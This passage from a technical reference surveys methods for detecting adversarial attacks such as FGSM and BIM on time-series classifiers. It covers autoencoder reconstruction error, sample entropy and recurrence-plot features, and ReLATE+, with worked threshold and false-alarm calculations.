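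| PenDigits | 7,494 | 86.0% |
| Libras | 180 | 62.8% |
| Articulary Word Recognition | 275 | 55.3% |
| UWave Gesture | 120 | 41.6% |
| Cricket | 108 | 36.1% |
| ERing | 30 | 23.3% |

An autoencoder reconstructs the series it trained on more accurately than new ones, so a reconstruction-error threshold set on training data is too low and flags too many clean series. The effect was small only on PenDigits, which has thousands of training series. Many UCR datasets are too small to set a good threshold from either training or held-out series. Coffee has only 28 training series, so even if all of them could be held out, the top 5% that determines the threshold would amount to 1.4 series. With 100 held-out series and a target of passing 95% of clean series, the true pass rate will typically miss the target by about two percentage points.

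### Three scores

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the series and its reconstruction:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2$$

The mean reconstruction error can hide a short disturbance. If an attacker adds a spike of 0.5 to one of 100 measurements and the autoencoder removes it, the mean squared error rises by only about 0.0025, although the largest single error is around 0.5. Meng and Chen therefore recommend using more than one norm, and found $L_1$ and $L_2$ together sufficient for their images.

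The other two scores use the classifier. Let $f(x)$ be its class probabilities for the series and $f(\hat{x})$ its probabilities for the reconstruction. Meng and Chen measure the gap between them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$D(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}\big(f(\hat{x})\,\|\,m\big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$. The divergence is 0 when the two outputs agree and at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, added the entropy of the output after reconstruction,

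$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\hat{x}) \ln f_k(\hat{x}),$$

which is 0 when the classifier is certain and $\ln K$ when it gives all $K$ classes the same probability.

The divergence and the entropy respond to different outcomes. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an unaltered series probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and an attack reverses them.

| Series and reconstruction | $f(x)$ | $f(\hat{x})$ | Divergence | Entropy |
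|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, rebuilt well | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.37 |
| Attacked, perturbation removed | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Attacked, perturbation partly removed | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Attacked, perturbation copied | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.0005 | 0.37 |

The divergence is highest when the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely. The entropy is then lower than for the clean series, because the classifier is confident again. The entropy is highest when the reconstruction falls between the classes. If the autoencoder copies the perturbation, neither score changes, and the reconstruction error barely changes.

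Softmax can hide a real difference between two sets of class scores. With scores of 20 and 0 for two classes, the classifier gives the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, and with scores of 8 and 0 it still gives 0.9997. Meng and Chen divide the scores by a "temperature" before applying softmax. A temperature of 10 changes these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.69, which are far enough apart to detect. They use temperatures of 10 and 40 in two separate detectors.

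### How much an attack adds to the error

Suppose that the autoencoder removes an FGSM perturbation $\eta$ completely, so that it rebuilds the attacked series exactly as it would have rebuilt the clean one. If $r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction's error on the clean series, the mean squared error after the attack is

$$E(x + \eta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (r_t + \eta_t)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t^2 + \frac{2}{T}\sum_t r_t\eta_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \eta_t^2.$$

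The first term is the clean error. The middle term is zero if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the clean errors. FGSM moves every measurement up or down by $\epsilon$, so the last term is $\epsilon^2$, and an attack with a budget of 0.10 adds 0.01.

Suppose an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on clean series are normally distributed with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.003. To pass 95% of clean series, the detection threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at about 0.0149. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.10$ raises the average error to 0.020, and the detector catches about 95% of attacked series. Halving $\epsilon$ to 0.05 cuts the added error to a quarter, so the average is only 0.0125 and the detector catches about 21%. The classifier may still mislabel most of the series the detector misses.

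These figures are optimistic. If the autoencoder copies half of the perturbation, an attack at 0.10 adds only as much error as one at 0.05, and the detection rate is again 21%. BIM and PGD can also change some measurements by less than the limit. If their changes were spread evenly between −0.10 and 0.10, they would add only $\epsilon^2/3$ to the error, and the detection rate would be about 30%. The middle term also matters on short series. With 100 measurements, chance correlation alone could raise or lower the error by around 0.002, and an attacker who knows the autoencoder could try to make the term negative.

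Reconstruction errors can't be negative and may not follow a normal distribution, so it is better to take the 95th percentile directly from the ranked held-out errors than to calculate it from their mean and standard deviation.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 of 100,000 series with a budget of 0.10. The detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean series, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. With a budget of 0.05, the share of alarms that are real falls to 0.4%.

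A stricter threshold raises that share but misses more attacks:

| Clean pass rate | Threshold | Caught at 0.10 | Caught at 0.05 | Real alarms at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0149 | 95% | 21% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.0170 | 84% | 7% | 7.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.0193 | 60% | 1% | 37% |

Published precision figures can hide this problem, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real data. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes an autoencoder that detects attacks on 3D printing. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of errors on clean validation data, 0.0019. The detector caught 96.1% of attacks, and 90.6% of its alarms were for real attacks. Those figures imply that about a third of the test samples were attacks. If only one sample in 1,000 were an attack, the detector's precision would be 1.9%, almost the same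 as in the worked example.

An operator can instead set the threshold by how many false alarms the staff can handle. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) sets an autoencoder's threshold so that it raises four or five false alarms a month. A system that checks one series a minute handles 43,200 in 30 days. If all of them were clean, a 95% pass rate would produce 2,160 false alarms. Limiting these to five would require a pass rate of about 99.99%, and setting a threshold reliably at that level takes tens of thousands of held-out series.

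How much a false alarm matters depends on how flagged series are handled. Sending 5% of series to a specialist may be too expensive, but classifying their reconstructions takes little extra computing and often gives the same label as the original series.

### What MagNet achieved on images

MagNet rejects the images its detector flags and passes the rest through a reformer before classifying them. Meng and Chen expected the detector to catch large perturbations and the reformer to remove the small ones it missed.

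On small colour photographs, FGSM at a budget of 0.025 (with pixels between 0 and 1) cut accuracy to 46.0%, and BIM cut it to 11.1%. MagNet raised both figures to 99.9%. This exceeds the classifier's 90.6% accuracy on clean images because the scoring rule counts an attacked image as a success if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly. A detector that rejected every input would score 100% on attacked images. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy to 86.8%. Meng and Chen allowed the three detectors together to reject at most 2.5% of clean images, so the reformer probably caused part of that loss.

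Smaller attacks were sometimes harder to stop. Against BIM with an $L_2$ limit, MagNet scored 83.3% at a budget of 0.50 but 76.3% at 0.25. A perturbation can be large enough to survive the reformer but too small to trigger the detector.

All the attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence. When Meng and Chen computed an attack through both the classifier and the reformer, with the detectors removed, accuracy fell to almost zero.

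### RADAR: an autoencoder for hospital records

RADAR adapts MagNet to multivariate time series. In 2025, *ReLATE+* still cited RADAR as the autoencoder method for such data, although *ReLATE+* uses Fourier and wavelet transforms to look for attacks. Wang and colleagues built RADAR to protect a classifier that predicts from intensive-care records whether a patient will die. The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database, and contain 19 measurements, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose. Wang and colleagues filled in missing values with averages, cut or padded every record to 48 hours, and rescaled each measurement to between 0 and 1.

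The classifier, a single-layer LSTM, had an accuracy of 89.4%. Always predicting survival would be right 90.5% of the time, because 30,344 of the 33,521 records are negative. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the predicted deaths, was 0.60.

RADAR's autoencoder is also recurrent. Its encoder processes the record forwards and backwards with two layers of LSTM cells and compresses the result into vectors of 16 and 32 numbers, from which the decoder starts. Wang and colleagues were concerned that such short vectors would lose information from long hospital stays, so they added an attention layer. For each hour it rebuilds, the decoder also receives a weighted average of the encoder's hidden states from all 48 hours, with the largest weights on the most relevant states.

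Better reconstruction makes the errors on clean records smaller and more consistent, but it does not guarantee better detection, contrary to their argument, because the attention layer also lets the decoder bypass the short code. A record contains 912 values and the hidden states contain several thousand, so the autoencoder has room to copy a perturbation.

RADAR flags a record if its reconstruction error, divergence or entropy exceeds the threshold for that score. Each threshold lets through 95% of clean records. Wang and colleagues report that RADAR detected more than 90% of attacked records. The detection rate rose with perturbation size. Entropy contributed by far the most to detection, and RADAR caught many more attacks than a version with only MagNet's two scores.

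The size of the attacks helps to explain why. In Wang and colleagues' $L_\infty$ attack, the absolute changes in a successfully attacked record added up to 0.79 on average, and the largest was 0.12. The sum of the squared changes can't exceed the product of those two numbers, about 0.094. Averaged over 912 values, that sum adds at most about 0.0001 to the mean squared error, as much as FGSM with a budget of 0.01. Such a change could hardly have been detected from the reconstruction error unless that error varied extremely little between clean records.

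### Why RADAR's detection rate may not apply to FGSM or PGD

Wang and colleagues didn't test RADAR against FGSM or PGD. Their attack searches for the record $x'$ that minimises

$$\max\big(l_{\text{true}} - l_{\text{false}},\, -k\big) + \alpha\,\|x' - x\|_p - \beta\,N(x;\, x', I),$$

where $l_{\text{true}}$ and $l_{\text{false}}$ are the classifier's scores for the right and wrong labels before softmax. The second term penalises large changes. The last is a Gaussian density centred on the attacked record, which they added to make attacked records follow the same distribution as clean ones. With an identity covariance matrix $I$, however, this density depends only on the $L_2$ distance between $x$ and $x'$, so it is really another penalty on size. It did make the attacks smaller. In the $L_1$ version, the total change needed to flip a label fell from 0.82 to 0.52.

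The constant $k$ sets how far the attack must push the wrong label's score above the right one's. Wang and colleagues write that it is commonly 0. At 0, pushing further after the label has flipped doesn't improve the attack's objective, so many attacked records lie close to the boundary between the classes. A small change during reconstruction then leaves the classifier uncertain, and the entropy is high. PGD keeps raising the loss and can make the classifier confident in the wrong label. If the autoencoder reproduced that perturbation, the entropy would be low. But FGSM changes all 912 values by the full budget, which should make the reconstruction error more useful. RADAR could therefore do better or worse against FGSM and PGD than its published figure suggests.

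RADAR's handling of flagged records also limits its use. Wang and colleagues describe passing the reconstruction to the classifier, but in the tests with the detector they reversed the predicted label instead. This works only with two classes, because with five, for example, knowing that a label is wrong still leaves four possibilities.

Reversing the labels of flagged records also slightly improved accuracy on clean records. That can happen only if the classifier had mislabeled more than half of the flagged clean records. In this case RADAR was detecting the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which is useful but different from detecting attacks. With a more accurate classifier, reversing labels after false alarms would mostly turn correct labels into wrong ones.

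Each of RADAR's three thresholds rejects 5% of clean records, so together they reject 15% if they flag different records, and $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%, if the scores are independent. The total stays at 5% only if all three scores flag the same records. Part of RADAR's advantage over the version with two scores may therefore come from rejecting more clean data. To guarantee an overall pass rate of 95%, each threshold would have to let through about 98.3% of clean records. It is simpler to measure the combined pass rate on held-out clean data and adjust the thresholds until it reaches 95%.

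### Training the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's output

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that faithful reconstruction is the wrong goal for this kind of defence. An autoencoder that aims to match its input as closely as possible has no reason to remove a change as small as an adversarial perturbation. They therefore train the autoencoder to minimise

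$$\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big)$$

on clean data, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The reconstruction has to lead to the same class probabilities, but it doesn't have to resemble the input. They expect a perturbation that works near the original input to lose its effect at the reconstruction, which may be far away. The same divergence serves as the detection score.

They compared this autoencoder with one that had the usual squared-error loss, and classified the reconstructions of images attacked with FGSM:

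| Images and classifier | Clean | Attacked | Squared-error autoencoder | Output-preserving autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 99.3% | 17.1% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Clothing, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 13.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Photographs, small network, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 80.2% | 0.4% | 59.0% | 75.5% |
| Photographs, ResNet-56, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 93.2% | 1.4% | 16.2% | 78.8% |

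The training goal hardly mattered on the simple images but made a large difference on photographs. The squared-error autoencoder compresses 3,072 pixel values into 40 numbers, so its reconstructions may have been too blurred for the classifier even without an attack. Perturbations copied into the reconstruction are probably not the reason, because accuracy should then vary with their size. With this autoencoder, ResNet-56 had the same accuracy of about 16% at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and almost the same under two other attacks. The output-preserving autoencoder can use its 40 numbers for whatever the classifier needs. This would also help with long series, where a short code has to leave out most of the detail.

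The drawback is that the reconstruction can look like noise. A cardiologist could not use it as a cleaned-up ECG.

The method is available in Alibi Detect, a Python library from the company Seldon. Seldon's documentation page, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, describes a procedure that differs from MagNet's in that it reforms only the flagged inputs, so reconstruction can't harm the rest. A user who wants recognisable reconstructions can add squared-error loss, whose weight is zero by default. The page recommends the method for tabular and image data and does not mention time series. Its example sets the threshold so that 95% of the training data pass. On a small dataset, held-out series would be safer, for the reason Kühne and colleagues' pass rates illustrate.

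### Comparing labels before and after reconstruction

Kühne and colleagues do not use a threshold. Their supervisor classifies both the series and its reconstruction, and accepts the label only if both get the same one. This tests whether the classifier can handle an input rather than whether the input is unusual. They use a variational autoencoder, which encodes each series as a normal distribution and rebuilds the series from a random sample of that distribution.

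They tested the method on sensor noise rather than attacks. With noise of 0.5 standard deviations, the threshold that had accepted 90% of the training series rejected every noisy series in five of the six datasets and 98% of those in PenDigits. The label comparison accepted 60% to 90% of the noisy series. On Articulary Word Recognition, which has 25 classes, it accepted 89.7%, and only 1.1% of the accepted labels were wrong.

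The method needs enough classes to make it unlikely that two wrong predictions agree by chance. Kühne and colleagues considered six the minimum, which rules out most of the examples in this reference, including Coffee and the CERN beam-loss windows. Even with more classes, the two predictions can agree and both be wrong. When they reversed one channel in time, the supervisor accepted 60% of PenDigits series, and 73% of the labels it accepted were wrong. An attack could have the same effect if its perturbation survived reconstruction, because both predictions would then be wrong in the same way.

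### Looking at where the error is

A perturbation that affects only part of the data may not raise the total error much, but it can change where the error occurs. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use this to protect a system that looks for malicious network traffic. The system represents 235 consecutive packets as a grid of bits, with one row per packet and 235 columns. The first 32 columns give the time since the previous packet. The attack is a version of FGSM that alters only these timing columns, so the addresses and other fields stay valid. The detector computes the share of the reconstruction error that falls in them:

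$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{timing columns}} |x - \hat{x}|}{\sum_{\text{all columns}} |x - \hat{x}|}$$

For traffic from internet-connected cameras, the share averaged 0.04 without the attack and 0.32 with it. A threshold of 0.16 caught 38,947 of 39,058 attacked windows, with two false alarms. Within that total, however, the detector caught only 28% and 24% of attacks on two kinds of traffic involving a smart light bulb.

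Bunzel and Siwakoti chose the timing columns because they knew the attack would change them. They acknowledge that an attacker could alter other fields instead, and that they tested only FGSM, with an attacker unaware of the detector. The attack was also impractical, because saving the altered traffic as ordinary packet files rounds the times to whole microseconds and undoes most of the perturbation. The high detection rate is for altered arrays in memory, which an attacker could not have sent over a network in that form.

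The same calculation works for any multivariate series, with the share of error computed for each sensor. It suits attacks in which the attacker controls one sensor out of many. It is much less useful when an attack changes every sensor's readings at every step, because the extra error is spread across all the sensors.

### False alarms from noise, rare classes and drift

Random noise raises the reconstruction error just as an attack does, so the error alone can't distinguish the two. In the worked example, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 would add 0.01 to the mean squared error, the same amount as FGSM with a budget of 0.10. *Automatic Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Single-Lead ECG Using Deep Learning* uses an autoencoder's error to find recordings too noisy to diagnose. Such recordings made up 3.3% of the data, and the best version gave a randomly chosen noisy recording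 a higher error than a randomly chosen recording from the rest 91% of the time.

Scores based on the classifier's output are less sensitive to harmless noise. Vacanti and Van Looveren added blur, noise and other common defects to photographs. Their score was on average 2.9 to 5.9 times higher when the defect changed a correct prediction to a wrong one than when it left the prediction unchanged. Such a score is therefore also useful for detecting errors that no attack caused.

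Rare classes cause false alarms because the autoencoder has few examples of them to learn from. *Abnormal ECG detection based on an adversarial autoencoder* uses this effect to screen for heart problems, by training only on normal ECGs and treating a high error as a sign of disease. In an attack detector, the same effect would flag the patients who most need a correct diagnosis. An overall pass rate can hide this. If a class makes up 2% of the clean data, a detector could reject all of it and still pass 98% of the data. Deaths make up 9.5% of the hospital records that RADAR protects, so a threshold that rejects 5% of clean records could reject more than half of the records of patients who died. An evaluator should therefore report the clean pass rate for each class.

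Thresholds also go out of date as normal data drifts. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (Xu and Li, 2026) lists ageing sensors, temperature changes and new operating conditions as causes of harmless drift, and notes that reconstruction error can be very sensitive to normal changes in industrial data. In the worked example, a rise in the average clean error from 0.010 to 0.012 would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 16%. In a factory, rejecting that much normal data could stop production. Xu and Li point out that some attackers may want this, and try to flood the operators with alarms instead of changing a label.

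Recalculating the threshold from recent data corrects for drift, but that data may include undetected attacks. If 5% of the recent series in the worked example had been attacked with a budget of 0.10, recalculating the 95% threshold would raise it from 0.0149 to 0.0171, and the detector would catch 83% of such attacks instead of 95%.

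## Detecting attacked series with statistical features

A detector can compute a few statistics that describe each series, such as how irregular it is, and flag series whose values are unusual for clean data. This requires only a small outlier model with a handful of inputs, not a second neural network. An autoencoder, which detects attacks by rebuilding each series, needs more data, tuning and computing, so it is worth building only if it catches more attacks than the statistical detector while passing the same share of clean series.

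### The trace of a sign step

The sawtooth that FGSM and BIM often add to a series stands out most where the signal was smooth. Pialla and colleagues measure smoothness with the average squared second difference:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}(x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2$$

Each term of $s$ compares a measurement with its two neighbours and is zero if the three lie on a straight line. For a z-normalised sine wave that repeats every 50 steps, $s$ is about 0.00025. If the signs of an FGSM perturbation vary at random from step to step, the attack adds $6\epsilon^2$, which is 0.06 at a budget of 0.1, or about 240 times the clean value. If the signs strictly alternate, it adds $16\epsilon^2$, or 0.16. Either perturbation adds only $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$ to an autoencoder's mean squared error, even if the autoencoder removes it completely.

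The attack's trace disappears in a noisy signal. If random noise makes up a quarter of the series' variance, $s$ is about 1.5 before the attack and 1.56 after it. Over 286 steps, $s$ varies by chance by about 12% from one series to the next, which would hide the attack's 4% rise.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, show both situations within one series attacked with BIM. They compared the spread of the values in five-step windows before and after the attack. The spread rose less than fivefold in a stretch where the signal ranged from 0 to 1, but more than fivefold at almost every point in a nearly flat stretch.

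### Sample entropy and fluctuation analysis

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) presented one of the first detectors for attacked time series. The detector relies on two features, sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis, which researchers had long used to study irregular signals.

Sample entropy measures how often stretches of a series that look alike for $w$ steps still look alike one step later:

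$$SE(w, r) = -\ln\frac{A}{B}$$

$B$ is the number of pairs of stretches of length $w$ that differ by less than $r$ at every step, and $A$ is the same count for length $w + 1$. The tolerance $r$ is usually 0.2 times the standard deviation of the series. A perfectly repetitive series has a sample entropy of 0.

Take the series $(1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, -1, -1)$ with $w = 2$ and $r = 0.2$. A stretch of three steps can start at any of the first six positions, so the calculation uses those six for both lengths. At length 2, the stretches starting at steps 1 and 5 match, and so do those starting at steps 2 and 6, so $B = 2$. Both pairs still match at length 3, so $A = 2$ and the entropy is 0. Now suppose an attack with a budget of 0.15 changes the series to

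$$(1.15,\ 0.85,\ -0.85,\ -1.15,\ 1.15,\ 0.85,\ -0.85,\ -0.85).$$

The fourth and eighth values, which used to be equal, now differ by 0.3. The second pair therefore no longer matches at length 3, so $A$ drops to 1 and the entropy rises to $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

The tolerance limits how small an attack this feature can detect. With a budget of 0.05, two equal measurements can end up at most 0.1 apart, so both pairs would still match. Real series also contain pairs that only just match, and a smaller change can stop those from matching.

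Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far a series strays from a straight line over short windows. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from every measurement and replace the series with its running total, $\tilde{x}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \bar{x})$.
2. Cut the running total into windows of $w$ steps.
3. Fit a straight line to each window by least squares, and call the fitted values $\hat{x}_{w,t}$.
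4. Compute the root mean square distance from the lines:

$$F(w) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\tilde{x}_t - \hat{x}_{w,t})^2}$$

The steady rise $(-0.5, -0.3, -0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5)$ has the running total $(-0.5, -0.8, -0.9, -0.8, -0.5, 0)$. In each window of three steps, the squared distances from the fitted line add up to 0.0067, so $F(3) = \sqrt{0.0133/6} = 0.047$. An alternating perturbation of 0.1 turns the rise into a staircase, $(-0.4, -0.4, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4)$. The squared distances then add up to 0.0267 in the first window and zero in the second, where the running total is exactly straight, and $F(3)$ rises to 0.067.

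When Kim and colleagues attacked series with BIM, sample entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.30, while the fluctuation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11. Sample entropy differed most for short stretches, as one would expect if the attack mainly disturbs the relation between neighbouring measurements.

### An outlier model trained on clean series

A defender rarely has examples of the attacks to come, so Abdu-Aguye and colleagues trained their detector on clean series alone. They used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training points. If $v$ holds the features of a new series and $v_i$ those of the $i$-th clean training series, the model flags the new series when

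$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\|v - v_i\|^2} < \rho.$$

Each term is close to 1 if the two series have similar features and close to 0 if they don't, so a low sum means the new series resembles few of the clean ones. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the cut-off $\rho$, and the variance of the features determines $\gamma$.

The detector's accuracy on FGSM and BIM attacks reached 97% on the best dataset. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report that it worked on only 72 of the 85 UCR datasets they consider, because the feature calculation returned unusable values on the other 13. They don't say which feature failed, but it may have been sample entropy, because if no pair matches at the longer length, $A$ is 0 and the logarithm is undefined.

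The accuracy also depends on the mix of test series. In one test, half of the series were clean and half were attacked. The model is set to treat 10% of the training series as outliers, so a detector that caught every attack but rejected 10% of clean test series would score 95%. In another test, two thirds of the series were attacked, so flagging every series would have scored 67%. If the detector flags about 10% of clean series, nearly all alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare.

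### The recurrence-plot detector

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar replaced the two features in 2023 with a method that turns the series into a picture. A recurrence plot is a square table that compares every measurement with every other. Similar values give dark cells and different values give bright ones, so repeated patterns in the series become repeated patterns in the picture. The detector works in five steps:

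1. Compute the plot, $R(t, u) = |x_t - x_u|$, for every pair of time steps.
2. Make two altered copies with morphological opening and closing, which are standard operations for cleaning up images. Opening replaces each cell with the lowest value in its neighbourhood and then each result with the highest, which removes small bright spots. Closing does the same in the reverse order, which fills in small dark spots.
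3. Even out brightness and contrast in all three plots. From each cell, subtract a weighted average $\mu$ of the 7-by-7 block around it, and divide by the block's standard deviation $\sigma$ plus 1, giving $(R - \mu)/(\sigma + 1)$.
4. Fit a generalised Gaussian, an adjustable bell curve with two parameters, to the values in each plot. Two parameters for each of three plots make six features.
5. Pass the six features to a one-class support vector machine with the same settings as in the 2020 detector.

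A flat stretch of signal shows why opening and closing help. Before an attack, every cell in that part of the plot is 0, and neither operation changes it. If a perturbation alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, measurements an even number of steps apart stay equal and those an odd number of steps apart differ by 0.2, so the plot becomes a chequerboard of 0 and 0.2. With a three-by-three neighbourhood, opening turns every cell to 0 and closing turns every cell to 0.2. The opened and closed copies, which were identical before the attack, now differ everywhere.

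Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar kept all six parameters instead of taking the differences between the plots, because datasets respond differently to the two operations and the outlier model can learn what is normal for each. For a series with several channels, they suggest computing six features per channel and joining them into one list.

The method produced usable features on all 85 datasets. It ranked significantly above the 2020 detector on the FGSM and BIM series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had released, and again on new MIM and PGD attacks with smaller steps. It also ranked above nine other ways of summarising a recurrence plot, most of them general-purpose measures of image texture. One of those texture measures also beat the 2020 detector, so some of the improvement may come simply from using the plot. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report only ranks, not detection rates, so we can't tell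 how many attacks the method misses.

All these tests assumed an attacker who didn't know about the detector. The comparison also left out autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the six features detect attacks better or worse than reconstruction error does.

They checked whether the features could distinguish attacks from ordinary noise. On two datasets, BeetleFly and 50words, they added random noise of the same strength as the attack and mapped the features in two dimensions. The noisy series were clearly separate from both the attacked and the clean ones, so the features contain enough information to tell noise from an attack, at least on these two datasets. However, a one-class model is trained only on clean series, and it would probably flag the noisy ones too because they lie far from the clean ones.

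Computing the features was on average 3.65 times as fast as in the 2020 method on a consumer laptop, and seven times as fast in the best case. The advantage shrinks for longer series because the plot grows with the square of the number of steps. A Coffee series of 286 steps needs about 82,000 cells, and the longest series in the archive, with 2,709 steps, needs 7.3 million. At that length the method was slower than the old one, running at 0.62 times its speed.

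Abdu-Aguye (2025) reports an average speed-up of about fivefold for the recurrence-based detector in the doctoral thesis *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification*. Citing the limitations of detection, Abdu-Aguye then develops a small network that instead repairs the distortions an attack causes inside the classifier.

### Detection rates on 55 datasets

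Kim and colleagues report detection rates, which the rankings don't include. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on each dataset, attacked all three with a budget of 0.1, and computed sample entropy and fluctuation for window sizes of 3, 5, 7 and 9. They then trained an ordinary support vector machine to separate clean from attacked series. The table gives its accuracy on test series, where guessing would score 50%.

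| Dataset | Fully connected: FGSM / BIM | Convolutional: FGSM / BIM | LSTM: FGSM / BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OliveOil | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Coffee | 100% / 98% | 100% / 77% | 100% / 79% |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 97% / 97% | 66% / 68% | 54% / 54% |
| TwoLeadECG | 74% / 73% | 88% / 73% | 66% / 53% |
| ECG200 | 68% / 62% | 56% / 56% | 50% / 50% |
| ShapeletSim | 57% / 56% | 56% / 56% | 61% / 64% |
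| PigArtPressure | 51% / 51% | 53% / 53% | 51% / 51% |
| Average of 55 datasets | 88% / 87% | 87% / 81% | 85% / 78% |

These averages probably overstate how well a detector would work in real use. Unlike the one-class detectors, the support vector machine was trained on examples of the attacks. Kim and colleagues also list only datasets on which detection was better than chance.

Smoothness explains part of the pattern. Detection was nearly perfect on OliveOil and Meat, which consist of smooth food spectrographs, and poor on ShapeletSim, whose simulated series are mostly random noise. Smoothness doesn't explain the result on PigArtPressure, which records blood pressure. That dataset joined the archive in 2018 and may be one of those that were not normalised. If so, a budget of 0.1 could be tiny compared with the signal, which would make the attack hard to detect, but it might also do little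 harm.

Detection also depends on which network is attacked. On LargeKitchenAppliances, the detector classified 97% of series correctly when the attack targeted the fully connected network, but its accuracy was close to chance when the attack targeted the LSTM. An FGSM perturbation follows the signs of the network's gradient, so the attack is less jagged when the gradient keeps the same sign over many neighbouring steps. A detection rate measured with one classifier may therefore not hold for another.

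Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell clean series from BIM-attacked ones using the raw series instead of hand-made features, and it was right only 62% of the time. They used different datasets and attacked a different classifier, and they expected a deeper network to do better. Still, a few well-chosen statistics can be a strong baseline when training series are scarce.

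Kim and colleagues also found that an attacker can evade detectors based on these features.

### ReLATE+: screening whole batches

*ReLATE+* checks the frequencies in a series for traces of an attack. It learns what clean training series look like after a Fourier transform, which splits a whole series into waves of different frequencies, and after a wavelet transform, which also records where in the series each frequency occurs. With each transform, it flags series that differ too much from the clean ones.

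The system then classifies the whole batch by the share of series flagged, using whichever method flagged more. It treats the batch as clean if the share is below 13%, as fully attacked if it is above 87%, and as partly attacked in between. If the batch is partly attacked, the system divides the data into five segments and tests each one.

The experiments used six multivariate datasets, 14 classifiers and seven attacks, with a budget of 0.1 for the attacks that have one. *ReLATE+* correctly labelled 40 of the 42 combinations of dataset and attack as fully attacked. It labelled the other two as partly attacked, so it raised an alarm for all 42. Those two combinations involved DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips a label.

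The Fourier method recognised five of the six clean datasets as clean. The exception was BasicMotions, where it flagged every clean series and missed every series attacked with BIM. Two more clean datasets came within a percentage point of the 13% limit. That limit came from tests on validation data from the same six datasets, so a new dataset could easily be misclassified.

Smaller attacks were much harder to detect. The figures below are the average shares of attacked series each method flagged across the six datasets.

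| Attack | Fourier, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Fourier, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Wavelet, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Wavelet, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.4% | 83.3% | 44.0% | 92.7% |
| BIM | 57.1% | 82.8% | 44.9% | 90.6% |
| MIM | 58.4% | 83.9% | 44.7% | 91.9% |
| AutoPGD | 53.5% | 81.8% | 42.7% | 90.3% |

Judging series in batches also misses rare attacks. If an attacker alters five series out of 100 and the detector flags exactly those five, *ReLATE+* still treats the batch as clean because only 5% of it was flagged. The method suits an operator who suspects tampering with a whole data feed, but not one who has to protect individual diagnoses.

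When the detector flags a series, a second model classifies the attack into one of two families. One contains FGSM, BIM, MIM and AutoPGD, and the other contains DeepFool and two other attacks that don't use sign steps. Unlike the detector, this second model must be trained on attacked examples. Its average accuracy was 88.69%.

To choose a classifier, *ReLATE+* then searches earlier results for the most similar dataset under the same kind of attack. It takes the three classifiers that did best there, trains them on the new data and keeps the best. Averaged over clean, fully attacked and partly attacked data, the chosen classifier came within 2.02 percentage points of the best of all 14, measured by accuracy on clean data and by the attack's success rate on the rest. The chosen classifier could still be vulnerable. On UWaveGestureLibrary, a set of hand gestures, full attacks succeeded on 42.9%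 of series.

The paper reports 77.68% less computation than training and testing all 14 classifiers, although its figures for the three cases average 76.67%. Most of the saving comes from training three classifiers instead of 14, which alone would save about 79% if all 14 took equally long.

### When a feature detector suffices

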